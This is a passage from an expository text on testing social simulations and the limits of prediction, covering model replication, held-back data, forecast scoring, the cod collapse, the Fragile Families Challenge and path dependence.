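Other changes reversed Axelrod's result. The norm collapsed much sooner when Galan and Izquierdo lowered the mutation rate from one in a hundred to one in a thousand, and also when they divided the costs of punishing non-punishers by ten. They call the change in costs slight. It is large, but they have a good argument that it is more realistic. People may grumble at someone who is late for a meeting, but they seldom grumble at colleagues who don't complain about it.

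The way agents reproduce is a more serious problem. Axelrod's idea was only that successful strategies spread, and a programmer can implement that in many ways. Galan and Izquierdo tried three alternatives to Axelrod's version. In one, which repeatedly picks two agents at random and copies the one with the higher score, the norm collapsed quickly and almost never recovered. A conclusion about how norms survive should not depend on this choice, because nothing in the theory favours one version over another.

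A defender could say that no society lasts for a million generations, and that a metanorm that works for a hundred is good enough. Galan and Izquierdo answer that nothing in the model fixes how much real time a generation represents, so nobody can say whether a hundred is a long time or a short one. They also point out that the computing power for their experiments did not exist in 1986. (Axelrod's five runs without the metanorm had ended in three different ways, and the conclusion drawn from them, that the norm usually collapses, turned out to be right.)

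### Matching several patterns at once

Ecologists have developed a partial remedy called pattern-oriented modelling. The modeller collects several patterns, preferably at different scales, and keeps only the rules that reproduce all of them. In the town with the S-shaped curve, the manufacturer cannot tell from totals whether falling prices or copying produced the curve, but could look up who bought first. The first tenth of buyers will be the richest tenth of households if falling prices explain the curve, but will have ordinary incomes if people copy households they visit at random.

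If a wrong rule has a one-in-five chance of matching any given pattern, it has a one-in-125 chance of matching three, provided the matches are independent. In Long House Valley they may not be. Axtell and colleagues report that their model also reproduced the clustering of settlements along the boundaries between zones and a gradual movement northwards, though its accuracy about exact locations varied from year to year. But the same map of maize yields affects both where people can live and how many can live there, so a model with a good map would probably get both partly right even with the wrong rule for choosing fields.

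Still, the positions of the farms would be a better test of that rule than the total number of households. Gunaratne and Garibay acknowledge that they did not test whether their new rules put the households in the right places.

DomWorld, a simulation of apes by the biologist Charlotte Hemelrijk, does better in this respect. Its apes have a position, a sex and a degree of dominance, and follow a few rules about approaching, fighting and fleeing that agree with what is known about real apes. It reproduces at least some features of how dominance is distributed, where individuals position themselves and how the sexes differ in real troops. Edmonds says that it establishes a credible alternative to existing explanations of these patterns. This claim is suitably modest, since other rules might produce the same patterns.

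Matching several patterns is also a weaker test if the modeller can keep trying. Edmonds makes this point about testing a finished model on data that were held back. A modeller whose model fails can change it and test it on the same data again, as often as necessary, and publish only the version that passed.

### Varying the model and writing it again

Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's settings to see which of them its results depend on. Galan and Izquierdo's work on mutation rates and payoffs is an example, and it shows how much a result can owe to settings that looked unimportant. (When a language model runs the agents, the wording of the prompt is one more setting to vary.)

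A sensitivity analysis can't show which setting is right. The finding that the metanorm holds for longer at a high mutation rate is useful only if we know what mutation corresponds to in a human society and how often it happens. An analysis that varies only the parameters also leaves the model's other assumptions untested. In the tag model, "no more than" was part of a rule, so adjusting the parameters would not have revealed its effect.

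Rewriting the program from its description is more likely to expose such details, because the second programmer has to make every choice again. When Janssen did this for the Anasazi model, he found that the article suggested households use up their maize month by month, while the original code worked in yearly steps. He followed the code. The article also gives the age at which a daughter starts a household as 15 in one table and 16 in another. These discrepancies may be harmless, but readers can't tell from the article alone.

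Edmonds and Hales conclude that nobody should trust a simulation that hasn't been independently replicated. This is a reasonable minimum standard, but ten programmers could replicate the price model exactly and all be wrong about a town where people imitate their neighbours.

### Evidence about the agents

Researchers can ask households why they bought shower heads, as the surveyors did on the street with the plumber. The manufacturer could also stop advertising in a randomly chosen half of the town's districts and compare sales. This experiment wouldn't reveal everything about how people decide, but it would answer the question on which the two models differed, without relying on people's accounts of their own motives.

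The hard test is still to check both the agents and the totals of the same model, because evidence about either alone is not enough. Part of this test cannot be done for Long House Valley, since nobody can interview the households. Axtell and colleagues based their rules on studies of later Pueblo communities and other subsistence farmers. This makes the rules plausible, but people in the thirteenth century may have chosen their fields differently.

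### Floating models

Edmonds uses the philosopher Marx Wartofsky's term "floating models" for models that evidence hardly constrains. Their assumptions seem plausible to the modeller, their output vaguely resembles some data, and their analysis is not general or thorough enough to be useful as mathematics. Such a model represents the modeller's idea of a process more than the process itself. It can make that idea seem better supported than it is, because people who have worked with the model start to see the world in its terms.

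Edmonds thinks floating models have some use, because playing with one can sharpen a person's intuition about how a process might work. But this mostly benefits the people who build and use the model, and Edmonds wants researchers to stop treating it as a sufficient reason to publish. If researchers copy and cite models because the models are fun, the field will produce more fun models, whether or not those models have anything to do with real societies.

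Edmonds deliberately names no examples, so it is hard to judge how many published models deserve the criticism. The criticism applies when someone offers a loose resemblance to data as a reason to believe in a mechanism. It would be unfair to a model like Schelling's when its author uses the model only to refute a claim about what segregation requires.

Edmonds would instead like researchers to eliminate possible explanations gradually. Even a model with many untested assumptions can help if comparing it with evidence rules out a possible process or makes it less likely. Edmonds compares this to the history of measurement, in which people used crude instruments to develop better ones. This approach would probably produce many complicated models, each tied to particular circumstances, which is less than many social scientists hope for.

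## How accurate social simulations have been at prediction

A record of successful predictions is better evidence for a model than a good fit to known data, because modellers cannot tune a model to data they have not seen. Edmonds and colleagues define a prediction as reliable, checkable, accurate enough to be useful, and about data unknown to the modeller. Much of what people call prediction fails to meet at least one of these criteria.

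### What counts as a prediction

A model can make correct predictions by luck. If 32 people each toss a coin to predict the winners of five two-candidate elections, on average one of them will get all five right. So a model needs several successes before it can be considered reliable, and its users need to know the conditions under which it works. That takes many separate cases, which social scientists seldom have. *Forecasting of infectious disease epidemics in sexual networks using attenuated renewal processes* (2026), which tests forecasts of mpox in five cities, says that individual epidemics provide too little data to distinguish reliably between forecasting methods. The researchers therefore added many simulated epidemics, but these can show which method works best only if they resemble real ones.

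A prediction can be about the past, as long as the modeller doesn't know the data. For example, a modeller could predict the contents of an old census that nobody has opened.

People must also be able to check the prediction. "Water-saving shower heads will catch on" is so vague that it can hardly be proved wrong, but people can check whether "at least seven of these ten households will have one by June" comes true. They can also check a prediction without a number, such as "turnout will not fall". *Weighted ensemble learning outperforms statistical, machine-learning, and deep-learning models for varicella forecasting* (2026), a study of chickenpox in Nanjing, distinguishes forecasts, which researchers compare with observed data, from projections, which assume that past dynamics will continue, and scenarios, which assume some specific change. Predictions about policies are often impossible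 to check. For example, a government that closes its schools never finds out what would have happened if it had kept them open, so nobody can check that scenario directly.

How accurate a prediction needs to be depends on the decision. A sales forecast that is wrong by 20 per cent may be good enough for a shop that can reorder within a week, but not for a manufacturer deciding whether to build a factory. Edmonds and the other modellers would like authors to state how much accuracy their purpose requires.

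### Why held-back data are a weak test

Testing a model on held-back data is a good way to catch overfitting if the modeller has never seen those data and tests only once. With enough attempts, even a bad model is likely to pass by chance. Suppose a worthless model has a one-in-ten chance of passing. If a modeller tries 20 versions, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent.

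Even a modeller who tests a model only once on held-back data may have been influenced by already knowing the outcome. Someone who builds a model of the American housing market today and holds back the data from after 2006 still knows that prices crashed, and is unlikely to build a model in which prices can't crash. The chickenpox study calls its output for 2024 and 2025 a forecast because the researchers held back the data for those two years. If they already had those data when they chose their models, Edmonds would wait to see how well the models predicted later data.

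### A naive rule for comparison

A simulation's prediction error means little unless it is compared with that of a simple rule that needs no model. In an invented example, a town used 200 million litres of water in January. One forecaster always predicts that next month's use will equal this month's, and another uses a simulation.

| Month | Actual use | "No change" | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
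| February | 202 | 200 | 206 |
| March | 199 | 202 | 195 |
| April | 203 | 199 | 207 |
| May | 204 | 203 | 200 |
| June (drought) | 150 | 204 | 160 |

From February to May, the simulation's average error is 4 million litres, compared with 2.5 million for the naive rule, so the water company would have done better without the simulation. Its author could still advertise it as 98 per cent accurate, because it is wrong by about 2 per cent each month.

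The result reverses in June, when the naive rule misses by 54 and the simulation by 10. Their average errors over the five months are now 12.8 and 5.2, so the simulation has the lower average, but only because of that month. June may well be the month the company cares about, but it is only one drought, and the company would need to see several more before relying on the simulation.

The naive rule should suit the data. If water use rises steadily every year, a prediction of no change is too easy to beat, and continuing the trend would be a fairer comparison. If use depends on the season, a good rule is to repeat the figure for the same month of the previous year.

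### Exchange rates and the 37 failed models

The most famous comparison of this kind tested 40 econometric models whose developers claimed they could predict. According to Edmonds and the other modellers, 37 of them failed completely on new data. They presume that the developers had adjusted their models to fit the data held back for testing, or that only the models that happened to fit were published.

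In the original study, *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (1983), Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff made the forecasts themselves instead of collecting published ones. They used three leading economic models, which explain exchange rates by such things as money supplies, incomes and interest rates, and several purely statistical models. For each month from November 1976 to June 1981, they fitted the models to the data up to that month and forecast, up to a year ahead, the dollar's rate against the pound, the mark, the yen and an average of currencies. The naive rule was a random walk, which here means forecasting that the rate will stay at today's level.

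In the main comparison, none of the three economic models had a lower error than the naive rule at any horizon. The measure was the root mean square error, which squares the errors before averaging them, so that large misses count for more. In one variation, the naive rule's error in predicting the mark a year ahead was about 13 per cent, and the three models' errors were between 15 and 18 per cent.

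This was a lenient test, because Meese and Rogoff gave the economic models the actual future values of money supplies, incomes and other variables. Nobody could have made such forecasts at the time, so they were not predictions by Edmonds's definition. Failing such a lenient test is much stronger evidence against a model than passing it would be in its favour.

Some variants did beat the naive rule. With a different measure of expected inflation, one of the three models did so by 2 per cent a year ahead, averaged across currencies. Combining two forecasts sometimes helped, but no combination worked for more than one exchange rate. A researcher who had tried only a winning variant, and only on a currency where it won, could have published it in good faith as a success.

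Chance errors in estimating the models' coefficients do not seem to explain the failure. In a companion study, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models* (1983), Meese and Rogoff set the coefficients to a wide range of values taken from theory and earlier research. The models still predicted poorly up to a year ahead, though they sometimes did better over longer periods.

So the study supports the lesson that a model can fit past data well and still predict no better than a naive rule, but it doesn't support the count of 37 out of 40. It also isn't evidence that modellers tamper with held-back data, because the three models had earned their reputation by fitting the data used to estimate them. Economists have since made hundreds of attempts to beat the random walk. Some report success, particularly with models of how central banks set interest rates, but a model that works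 for one currency and period has tended to do badly for others.

The naive rule was also inaccurate. Its error for the yen was 3.7 per cent a month ahead and 18.3 per cent a year ahead, so a model could beat it and still be too inaccurate to be useful to an importer.

### The search for a successful agent-based prediction

The exchange-rate models are equations without interacting agents, so their failure is only indirect evidence about agent-based models. Edmonds, Polhill and Hales looked for direct evidence in 2019. In *Predicting Social Systems*, they challenged anyone who knew of a simulation that had predicted something about a complex social system to send them the documentation. Edmonds later reported that one person had offered a possible example, but it turned out to explain known data rather than predict anything. He had also begun to search the literature and had not found a convincing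 case.

No academic modeller answered the challenge with a convincing example of successful prediction. Because academics have every reason to publicise a success, this suggests that such successes are rare or don't exist. It doesn't prove it, since a company with a simulation that predicts its customers well has good reason to keep quiet about it.

### COVID-19 forecasts

The COVID-19 pandemic produced much better tests, because public "forecast hubs" collected forecasts from many teams every week, before anyone knew the outcome. According to *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* (2026), 67 teams contributed to the American hub between July 2020 and December 2021, and 48 to the European one in its first year.

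Edmonds was unimpressed by the early COVID-19 models. None had a good record, and modellers kept adapting them to the latest data, which Edmonds thought made the work more like explanation than prediction. But a team can keep updating its model and still make real predictions, as long as it records each forecast before the data that will test it arrive. Weather forecasters update their models with new data every day, and Meese and Rogoff refitted theirs every month.

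The hubs also compared teams' forecasts with a naive rule. *The influence of ensemble size and composition* (2026) describes the European hub's rule, which carried the last weekly figure forward and added a range of uncertainty based on past week-to-week changes. Teams had to submit a middle value and 11 ranges for each of 32 countries, up to four weeks ahead.

Scoring a range is harder than scoring a number, because a forecaster could always be right by saying "between zero and a million". *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* uses a measure called the weighted interval score, in which lower is better. For a single range from *l* to *u* that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − *α*, the score is

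(*u* − *l*) + (2/*α*) × (the distance by which the outcome falls outside the range)

Suppose two teams each give an 80 per cent range for next week's deaths, so *α* is 0.2. A team's score is the width of its range plus 10 points for every death by which the actual number falls outside it, and the lower score wins. One team predicts 900 to 1,100 deaths and the other 600 to 1,400. If 1,000 people die, the teams score 200 and 800, and the team with the narrower range wins. If 1,200 die, that team scores 200 + 10 × 100 = 1,200 and loses to the other team's 800. The full measure combines such scores for all the ranges with the error of the middle value.

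A forecasting team can predict middle values well but ranges badly, and the range may matter more to a hospital manager deciding how many beds to keep free. *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* (Colonna, Nane and colleagues, 2022) notes that forecasts from over 100 models were readily available, but that there was little published information on how well the models estimated their own uncertainty.

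Australia's combined forecast performed worst during the first Omicron wave, when a new variant was spreading and the epidemic was changing most, even though this was the only period when all four Australian teams took part. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* (2026) reports general agreement that the accuracy of epidemic forecasts also falls rapidly beyond a month, partly because people change how much they mix.

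*Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* (2025) compared mathematical models with experts' forecasts of where Ebola would spread in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Overall, the models and experts did about equally well, although the experts slightly overestimated the chance that a small number of cases would persist. A health ministry without access to Ebola specialists could reasonably use such a model. But the result doesn't show how well models would do on questions about the more distant future.

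### Choosing a policy months ahead

Governments and institutions often need predictions more than a month ahead. In the summer of 2020, Cornell University had to decide whether to bring its students back, and researchers there built a simulation to help. *Modeling for COVID-19 college reopening decisions* explains that nobody had yet accurately measured the parameters for how the virus behaved among students, and that the simulated number of infections depended heavily on them. The researchers set a plausible range for each parameter and ran the simulation with 2,000 combinations of values spread evenly across those ranges.

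They add that their model *could* reproduce what happened over the following year. Some combination of parameters gives roughly the right history, but in June 2020 nobody knew which combination to choose, so this falls well short of a prediction. The 2,000 runs were still useful because they showed how little anyone could be sure of and which measurements would help most, but they didn't show whether the model's structure was right.

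### The Newfoundland cod

Unlike Cornell's researchers, Canada's fishery scientists did not make their uncertainty clear, and the consequences were severe. On 2 July 1992, the Canadian government banned cod fishing off the northeast coast of Newfoundland and Labrador, and 30,000 people lost their jobs that day.

Edmonds and ní Aodha (2019) recount the history of the collapse in *Using Agent-Based Modelling to Inform Policy*. For much of the 1980s, the government's models showed the stock growing, and investment in the fishery continued. Inshore fishermen repeatedly said that something was wrong. Several commissions looked into their concerns, but relied on the same model-based assessments. In 1989 the fisheries department revised its models and found that it had overestimated the number of cod by up to a factor of two. With a twofold overestimate, a quota meant to let boats take a fifth of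 the fish would let them take two-fifths.

An official review found that scientists had been "lulled by false data signals" and were too confident in predictions based on short, unreliable series of data. Researchers still argue about how much overfishing, environmental change and poor management each contributed to the collapse, so the models were not the only cause. These models were not agent-based, but Edmonds and ní Aodha fear that agent-based models could do more harm, because they look more realistic and contain more unchecked assumptions.

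The fishermen could have been wrong, since they saw only the inshore part of the stock. But their reports were independent evidence, so a large disagreement with the model was a reason to check its figures before setting the next quota.

### Searching for ways a policy could fail

Edmonds and ní Aodha say they know of no agent-based model that has predicted reliably. They propose that modellers use simulations to discover ways a policy could go wrong, rather than to forecast what it will do or even how likely each outcome is. Officials could then plan for these failures and watch for early signs of them.

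Edmonds and ní Aodha use an imaginary fishery as their example. On a grid of patches, plants compete for resources, some animals eat the plants, and others evolve to eat those animals. The program saves the resulting ecosystem so every experiment can start from the same point. The researchers then removed fish at various constant rates and ran the program 20 times at each rate with different random numbers.

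The average catch was highest when boats took 50 fish per time step, but at every rate above 30, all the fish died out in at least one run. A manager who looked only at averages would therefore choose a rate that risks extinction. Fish numbers in this model rise and fall even without fishing, and boats that keep taking the same number when the population is low can wipe it out. Emptying one patch after another and taking the same number of fish at random across the grid had significantly different effects on the number of species at a rate of 40, but similar effects at a rate of 20.

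Edmonds and ní Aodha do not know whether real ecosystems resemble the simulated one, and they don't claim to predict anything. The exercise gives fishery managers a reason to ask whether a quota based on the average catch leaves enough fish for the population to survive a bad year. Biologists can investigate that without trusting the simulation.

But the method can't show that a policy is safe. An outcome that occurs in 5 per cent of runs has a 36 per cent chance of not appearing in 20 runs, and more runs won't reveal a danger that the modellers left out of the program. A flexible model can also produce too many disasters to prepare for. A ministry with the budget to prepare for three has to decide which are the most likely or the most harmful, and if the simulation can't supply the probabilities, someone has to estimate them another way.

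### Whether modellers should try to predict

The modeller Gary Polhill thinks the field should attempt prediction anyway. In 2018 Polhill invited colleagues to forecast that September's Swedish general election with agent-based models, in a light-hearted competition run through the European Social Simulation Association, or ESSA (2018). Polhill's main argument is that modellers ask people to use their results in decisions that may cost those people money, so it is only fair that modellers put their own models at risk. Polhill also argued that successful prediction would help establish agent-based modelling among social scientists, and that trying would show what prediction requires.

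Under the competition's rules, modellers would publish their code and give a probability for each possible government, and the other participants would bet tokens on the models they believed. The model that attracted the most tokens would win, as would the model that gave the highest probability to what actually happened. The competition could therefore have shown whether experienced modellers can recognise a good forecast.

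The second prize would have rewarded overconfidence, though. If one modeller gives the eventual government a 60 per cent chance and another gives it 100 per cent, the second wins, even if 60 per cent was the better judgement. A single election also couldn't have shown whether a model was reliable. Polhill had to cancel the competition, but still published an article that August, *Why the social simulation community should tackle prediction*.

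Chattoe-Brown (2022) argues in *Is Agent-Based Modelling the Future of Prediction?* that agent-based models can make a distinctive contribution to prediction in social science. *What kind of prediction?* (2023) finds that the field lacks a shared framework for prediction, which makes it hard to tell whether anyone is getting better at it.

Edmonds (2023), in *The practice and rhetoric of prediction*, recommends that modellers avoid giving the impression that a model can predict until others have independently and repeatedly verified that it can. He objects mostly to claiming that a model can predict, which is compatible with Polhill's argument about attempting prediction. Others can verify a model's predictions only if its author makes some, and Edmonds and the other modellers say that building a good predictive model means getting it wrong many times on data that are really unknown.

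The main disagreement is over how attempts at prediction affect people who aren't modellers. A minister who hears that a team is "testing a forecast" may remember only the forecast, as many readers of *The Limits to Growth* did. That is a good reason to keep early attempts away from policy, but not to stop making them. A modeller who advises a water company could give it a list of ways an appeal to save water might fail, and leave a sealed forecast of the appeal's effect with someone else. The company would plan around the list. After several droughts, it could open the sealed forecasts and check whether they had been more accurate than predicting no change.

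## Why social systems are hard to predict

Repeated failures to forecast a social outcome don't show whether better data or a better model could succeed. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, divide a forecast's error into ignorance and chance. Ignorance covers error from missing data, badly measured data and a wrong model, which research can reduce. Research can't reduce the error due to chance, and nobody can measure its size, because the effects of anything a forecaster hasn't thought to measure look the same as chance. Yan and Rahal therefore want researchers to say only how predictable an outcome is with current data and technology.

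This is good advice about how to read a poor score. But they also write that nobody can say how predictable an outcome is until every error of ignorance has been removed, which is too strict. We don't need a complete physics of lottery machines to know that next week's numbers can't be predicted. Someone who understands a process well enough can sometimes work out in advance a limit on how well it can be predicted.

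A process can also be unpredictable in one respect and predictable in another. Nobody can predict how one coin will land, but 10,000 tosses will almost certainly give between 4,800 and 5,200 heads. *As good as it gets?*, a paper on estimating the best possible forecast, cites a definition that covers both cases, under which a result is predictable if forecasters can give it well-calibrated probabilities and the range of likely outcomes is not too broad. (With well-calibrated probabilities, for example, events given a 30 per cent chance happen about 30 per cent of the time.) A 50 per cent forecast of heads on a single toss is perfectly calibrated, but the range of likely outcomes is too broad for the forecast to be useful.

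People influence each other, so their behavior may not average out the way independent coin flips do. Even one person's life is hard to predict.

### Missing knowledge

The best test of how well life outcomes can be predicted is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. It used data from a study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Researchers had interviewed the children, their parents and their teachers, tested the children and visited their homes. By the time the children were nine, the data set held 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families.

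The organisers asked teams to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the household had been evicted, how much material hardship it suffered, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training. Each team saw the outcomes for half the families and predicted them for the rest. The organisers scored the final predictions on families whose outcomes no team had seen. In total, 160 teams made valid submissions.

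The score compares a team's errors with those of someone who predicts the average for every family:

*R*² = 1 − (sum of the team's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors when predicting the average)

Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the average scores 0. The best submissions scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11 per cent smaller than the error from predicting the average, because it is the square root of 0.8, or 89 per cent, of that error. With a score of 0.05, it is only about 3 per cent smaller.

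The organisers also built a simple model with four variables: the mother's race, marital status and education when the child was born, and the outcome itself, or a closely related measure, at age nine. It was only slightly worse than the best submissions and beat many of the others. The teams used very different methods but made similar predictions, and they mostly went wrong on the same families. The errors therefore probably did not come from any one team's choice of method, though all the teams could have lacked the same information. For privacy reasons, the data left out genetic information and where the families lived.

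Researchers had published more than 750 articles using these data, so Salganik and colleagues ask how scientists can understand children's lives and yet predict them so badly. Part of the answer is that most of those researchers were studying averages. A correlation of 0.3 between parents' schooling and children's grades would be a substantial finding about families in general, but predicting grades from schooling alone would give an *R*² of only 0.09. A social worker deciding about one child needs a much more accurate prediction.

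For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 73 people from 40 of the families to find out why the errors remained. They deliberately chose many children whose grades had been much better or worse than the best model predicted. One girl, whom they call Bella, had a happy childhood until her father died unexpectedly, after the last data that the teams could use. Her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. A boy called Charles averaged 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, but the model had predicted 3.15. He attended school online, and that term he had moved from the dining room to the basement, where he played video games. His mother put a stop to this, and his grades recovered.

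In other cases, the survey could have recorded the cause but didn't. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities when Lola was small, but an elderly neighbour got the girl ready for school every morning. Nobody had asked about such neighbours. At age nine, Hennessey had answered in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available, but the two fought physically and her mother sometimes threw her out.

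More questions would help with Lola and Hennessey but would increase another source of error. Lundberg and colleagues divide the error into the differences between children who look identical in the data and the error in estimating the average for each such group. New variables reduce the differences within groups but make the averages harder to estimate, because fewer children share each combination of answers. Even if an expert cut the 12,942 variables to 1,000 and considered only their separate effects and their effects in pairs, a model would have to estimate 500,500 numbers from the 2,121 children whose grades the teams could learn from.

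The interviews are more useful for suggesting causes than for proving them. Many children who lose a father stay in school, and if Charles had got top marks, someone might have attributed them to the quiet basement. The lead interviewer didn't know the child's grades, but the researchers who interpreted the interviews did. They could have asked people who didn't know them to guess the grades from the transcripts, then checked whether those guesses were more accurate than the model's predictions. The interviews also can't show how much of the total error each cause accounts for.

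Lundberg and colleagues expect predictions of this kind to stay poor. Yan and Rahal are more hopeful. They say newer work using administrative records and children's autobiographical essays is beginning to reach high accuracy. Such sources could well reveal a neighbour like Lola's, but they probably would not have revealed that Bella's father was about to die.

### Path dependence

Even perfect knowledge of how a process works is sometimes not enough to predict its outcome. Pólya's urn, named after the mathematician George Pólya, starts with one red and one blue ball. You draw a ball at random, put it back with another of the same colour, and repeat. The urn is a simple model of anything that becomes more popular because it is already popular.

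The first draw is equally likely to be red or blue. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the second draw is red with probability ⅔. The chance of two reds is therefore ½ × ⅔ = ⅓. The chance of two blues is also ⅓, leaving ⅓ for one of each, so all three totals are equally likely.

This remains true however long the drawing goes on. The probability of drawing *k* reds and *n* − *k* blues in one particular order is

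*k*! (*n* − *k*)! / (*n* + 1)!

where *k*! means 1 × 2 × … × *k*. The order makes no difference, because the same numbers get multiplied together in a different sequence. There are *n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!) possible orders, and multiplying the two expressions gives 1/(*n* + 1) for every value of *k*. After 99 draws, for example, each number of reds from 0 to 99 has a probability of exactly one in a hundred.

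As the urn fills up, each new ball changes the proportions less. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, gives the theorem that the share of red always settles at some value, and that this value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Someone who knows the rule perfectly can predict that a tenth of all such urns will end up more than 90 per cent red, but can't predict whether this one will.

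Forecasts become more accurate soon after the drawing starts. If eight of the first ten draws are red, the urn holds nine red balls and three blue. Its long-run share of red has an expected value of 75 per cent and a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. If the urn is still three-quarters red when it holds 100 balls, the standard deviation is about 4 points. So people can often predict a path-dependent process fairly well if they wait, but by then it may be too late to invest in the winner.

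A small change to the rule reverses the result. In a variant by Bernard Friedman, each draw also adds some balls of the other colour. The share of red then always tends to one-half, and Pemantle notes that this happens even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and only one of the other. But halving an early lead then requires about 10¹⁵⁰ times as many draws as have already been made. The two urns have opposite long-run behaviour, but nobody could observe enough draws to tell them apart. A proof that a market eventually corrects itself is therefore of little use without some idea of how long that takes.

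### Eight charts for the same songs

Real history runs only once, so nobody can check whether a hit song would have been a hit again. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, published by Salganik, Dodds and Watts in 2006, described an experiment that avoided this problem. In the experiment, usually known as the Music Lab, 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a website for teenagers, could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers divided the rest at random among eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero.

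The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity among people who saw no counts. In the eight worlds, popular songs were more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, than when people chose independently. The worlds also differed more from each other than groups of independent listeners did. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the others.

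Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment in two forms. In one, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the other, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, which increased the inequality and the unpredictability. They attribute this to a stronger social signal, but people also tend to click on whatever is at the top of a list. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) describes follow-up experiments that tried to separate the two effects. One found that a song's or story's position had twice the effect of social influence, another found that ranking added more unpredictability than social influence did, and a third found no effect of social influence. The grid version is therefore clearer evidence that other people's choices matter, because its random order didn't favour the popular songs.

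Whoever designs the list may also be able to make the market more predictable. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) finds that if a site ranks songs by quality instead of popularity, social influence predictably turns the best songs into blockbusters. To do this, the site must first find out which songs are good, which is much easier in an experiment with an independent group than on the radio.

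The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt questions whether an option that becomes popular early by luck stays popular. In an experiment where each trial included enough choices for popularity to settle, the better option became the more popular one every time. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* explains how this can happen. Some people ignore the crowd and choose the better option, which makes it slightly more popular and gives others a reason to choose it too.

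*The marginal majority effect* (2024) suggests that which result occurs depends on whether the difference in quality between two options is larger than the advantage of being slightly ahead. Suppose that 60 per cent of people would choose song A over song B if they saw no counts. If being ahead is worth 5 percentage points, A still gets 55 per cent of new choices when B is ahead, and it catches up. If it is worth 15 points, A gets only 45 per cent and B stays ahead. The paper's experiments fit this pattern for matters of fact as well as taste. This helps explain the Music Lab's "almost any other result", since most of its songs were probably close enough in quality for a small lead to decide between them.

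### Clustered volatility

Some systems are quiet for long periods and then change a lot in a short time. Edmonds and Moss call this clustered volatility. They argue that it is normal in societies and that nobody can forecast when the bursts will come or how large they will be.

Moss and Edmonds list four features of the models that produce bursts of change. People don't change their behaviour without a strong reason, they interact, they influence each other without simply copying, and these social processes dominate the overall result. For example, if most households are nearly ready to change their habits, one household's decision may set off a hundred others, but if few are ready, the same decision has no effect. Before that decision, the two situations look the same from outside because nobody has changed their habits.

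The fourth condition makes the theory hard to test. If a society matches the first three and shows no bursts, a defender can always say that social processes didn't dominate there. Moss and Edmonds say they have found no counterexamples but that the generality of the result needs further investigation. Moss adds that larger companion models, which stakeholders help to build, have always shown unpredictable bursts, but that only a few such models exist.

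Bursts can also have a simpler cause. Moss found the same statistical pattern in supermarket sales, where a half-price offer could produce a burst without any shopper influencing another. The manager who set the date of the offer could predict the burst, but an analyst with only the sales figures couldn't.

Edmonds and Moss used kurtosis to measure how extreme the changes were in data on water use, the subject of their household model. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, so rare, very large deviations raise it sharply. It is 3 for the bell-shaped normal distribution, and in the water data it was 2490. When they averaged the readings in groups of 32, it fell to 15.7, which is still far above the normal value. Averaging therefore made the system look much calmer than it was.

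The figures are weaker evidence for bursts. A single extreme reading among about 2,500 identical ones would give a kurtosis of 2490, so a few faulty meters could have a large effect. If the readings had been independent, averaging them in groups of 32 would have reduced the kurtosis to about 80. If large changes had clustered together, it should have fallen less than that, because averaging does little to reduce extremes that occur side by side. It fell much further, perhaps because sharp rises were soon followed by sharp falls. The two kurtosis figures therefore show that there were extreme changes, but we would need to know when those changes happened to show that they clustered.

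### Has anyone forecast a turning point?

Edmonds and Moss also claimed that no statistical forecast had ever correctly predicted a turning point in the business cycle or the financial markets. In *Towards Good Social Science*, they say a little more carefully that there are no reported correct real-time forecasts of the bursts in financial indices or business cycles, or of the levels that follow them.

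The claim is probably false if taken literally. Long-term interest rates are usually higher than short-term ones, but American recessions have tended to follow periods when they were lower. In 1996 the economists Arturo Estrella and Frederic Mishkin published a model that estimates the probability of a recession from the gap between the two rates. Long-term rates fell below short-term ones in 2000 and in 2006, before the recessions that began in March 2001 and December 2007.

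But the signal isn't reliable. It also appeared in 2019, before the 2020 recession, but bond traders can't have known about the virus that caused that recession. It appeared again in late 2022 and lasted for about two years while the American economy kept growing. Even when it correctly predicted a recession, it gave neither the date nor the depth. Edmonds and Moss's claim would have been easier to defend if they had said that nobody had predicted turning points *reliably*.

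In 1998, Torben Andersen and Tim Bollerslev showed that standard econometric models in which the variance of a price change depends on recent changes could forecast about half of the day-to-day variation in the volatility of exchange rates. The models had seemed worse because earlier tests used a very noisy measure of volatility. Moss and Edmonds were therefore wrong to write in 2005 that nobody had demonstrated the predictive accuracy of such models.

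An invented model of this kind shows what such a forecast can and can't do:

tomorrow's variance = 0.1 + 0.1 × (today's change)² + 0.8 × today's variance

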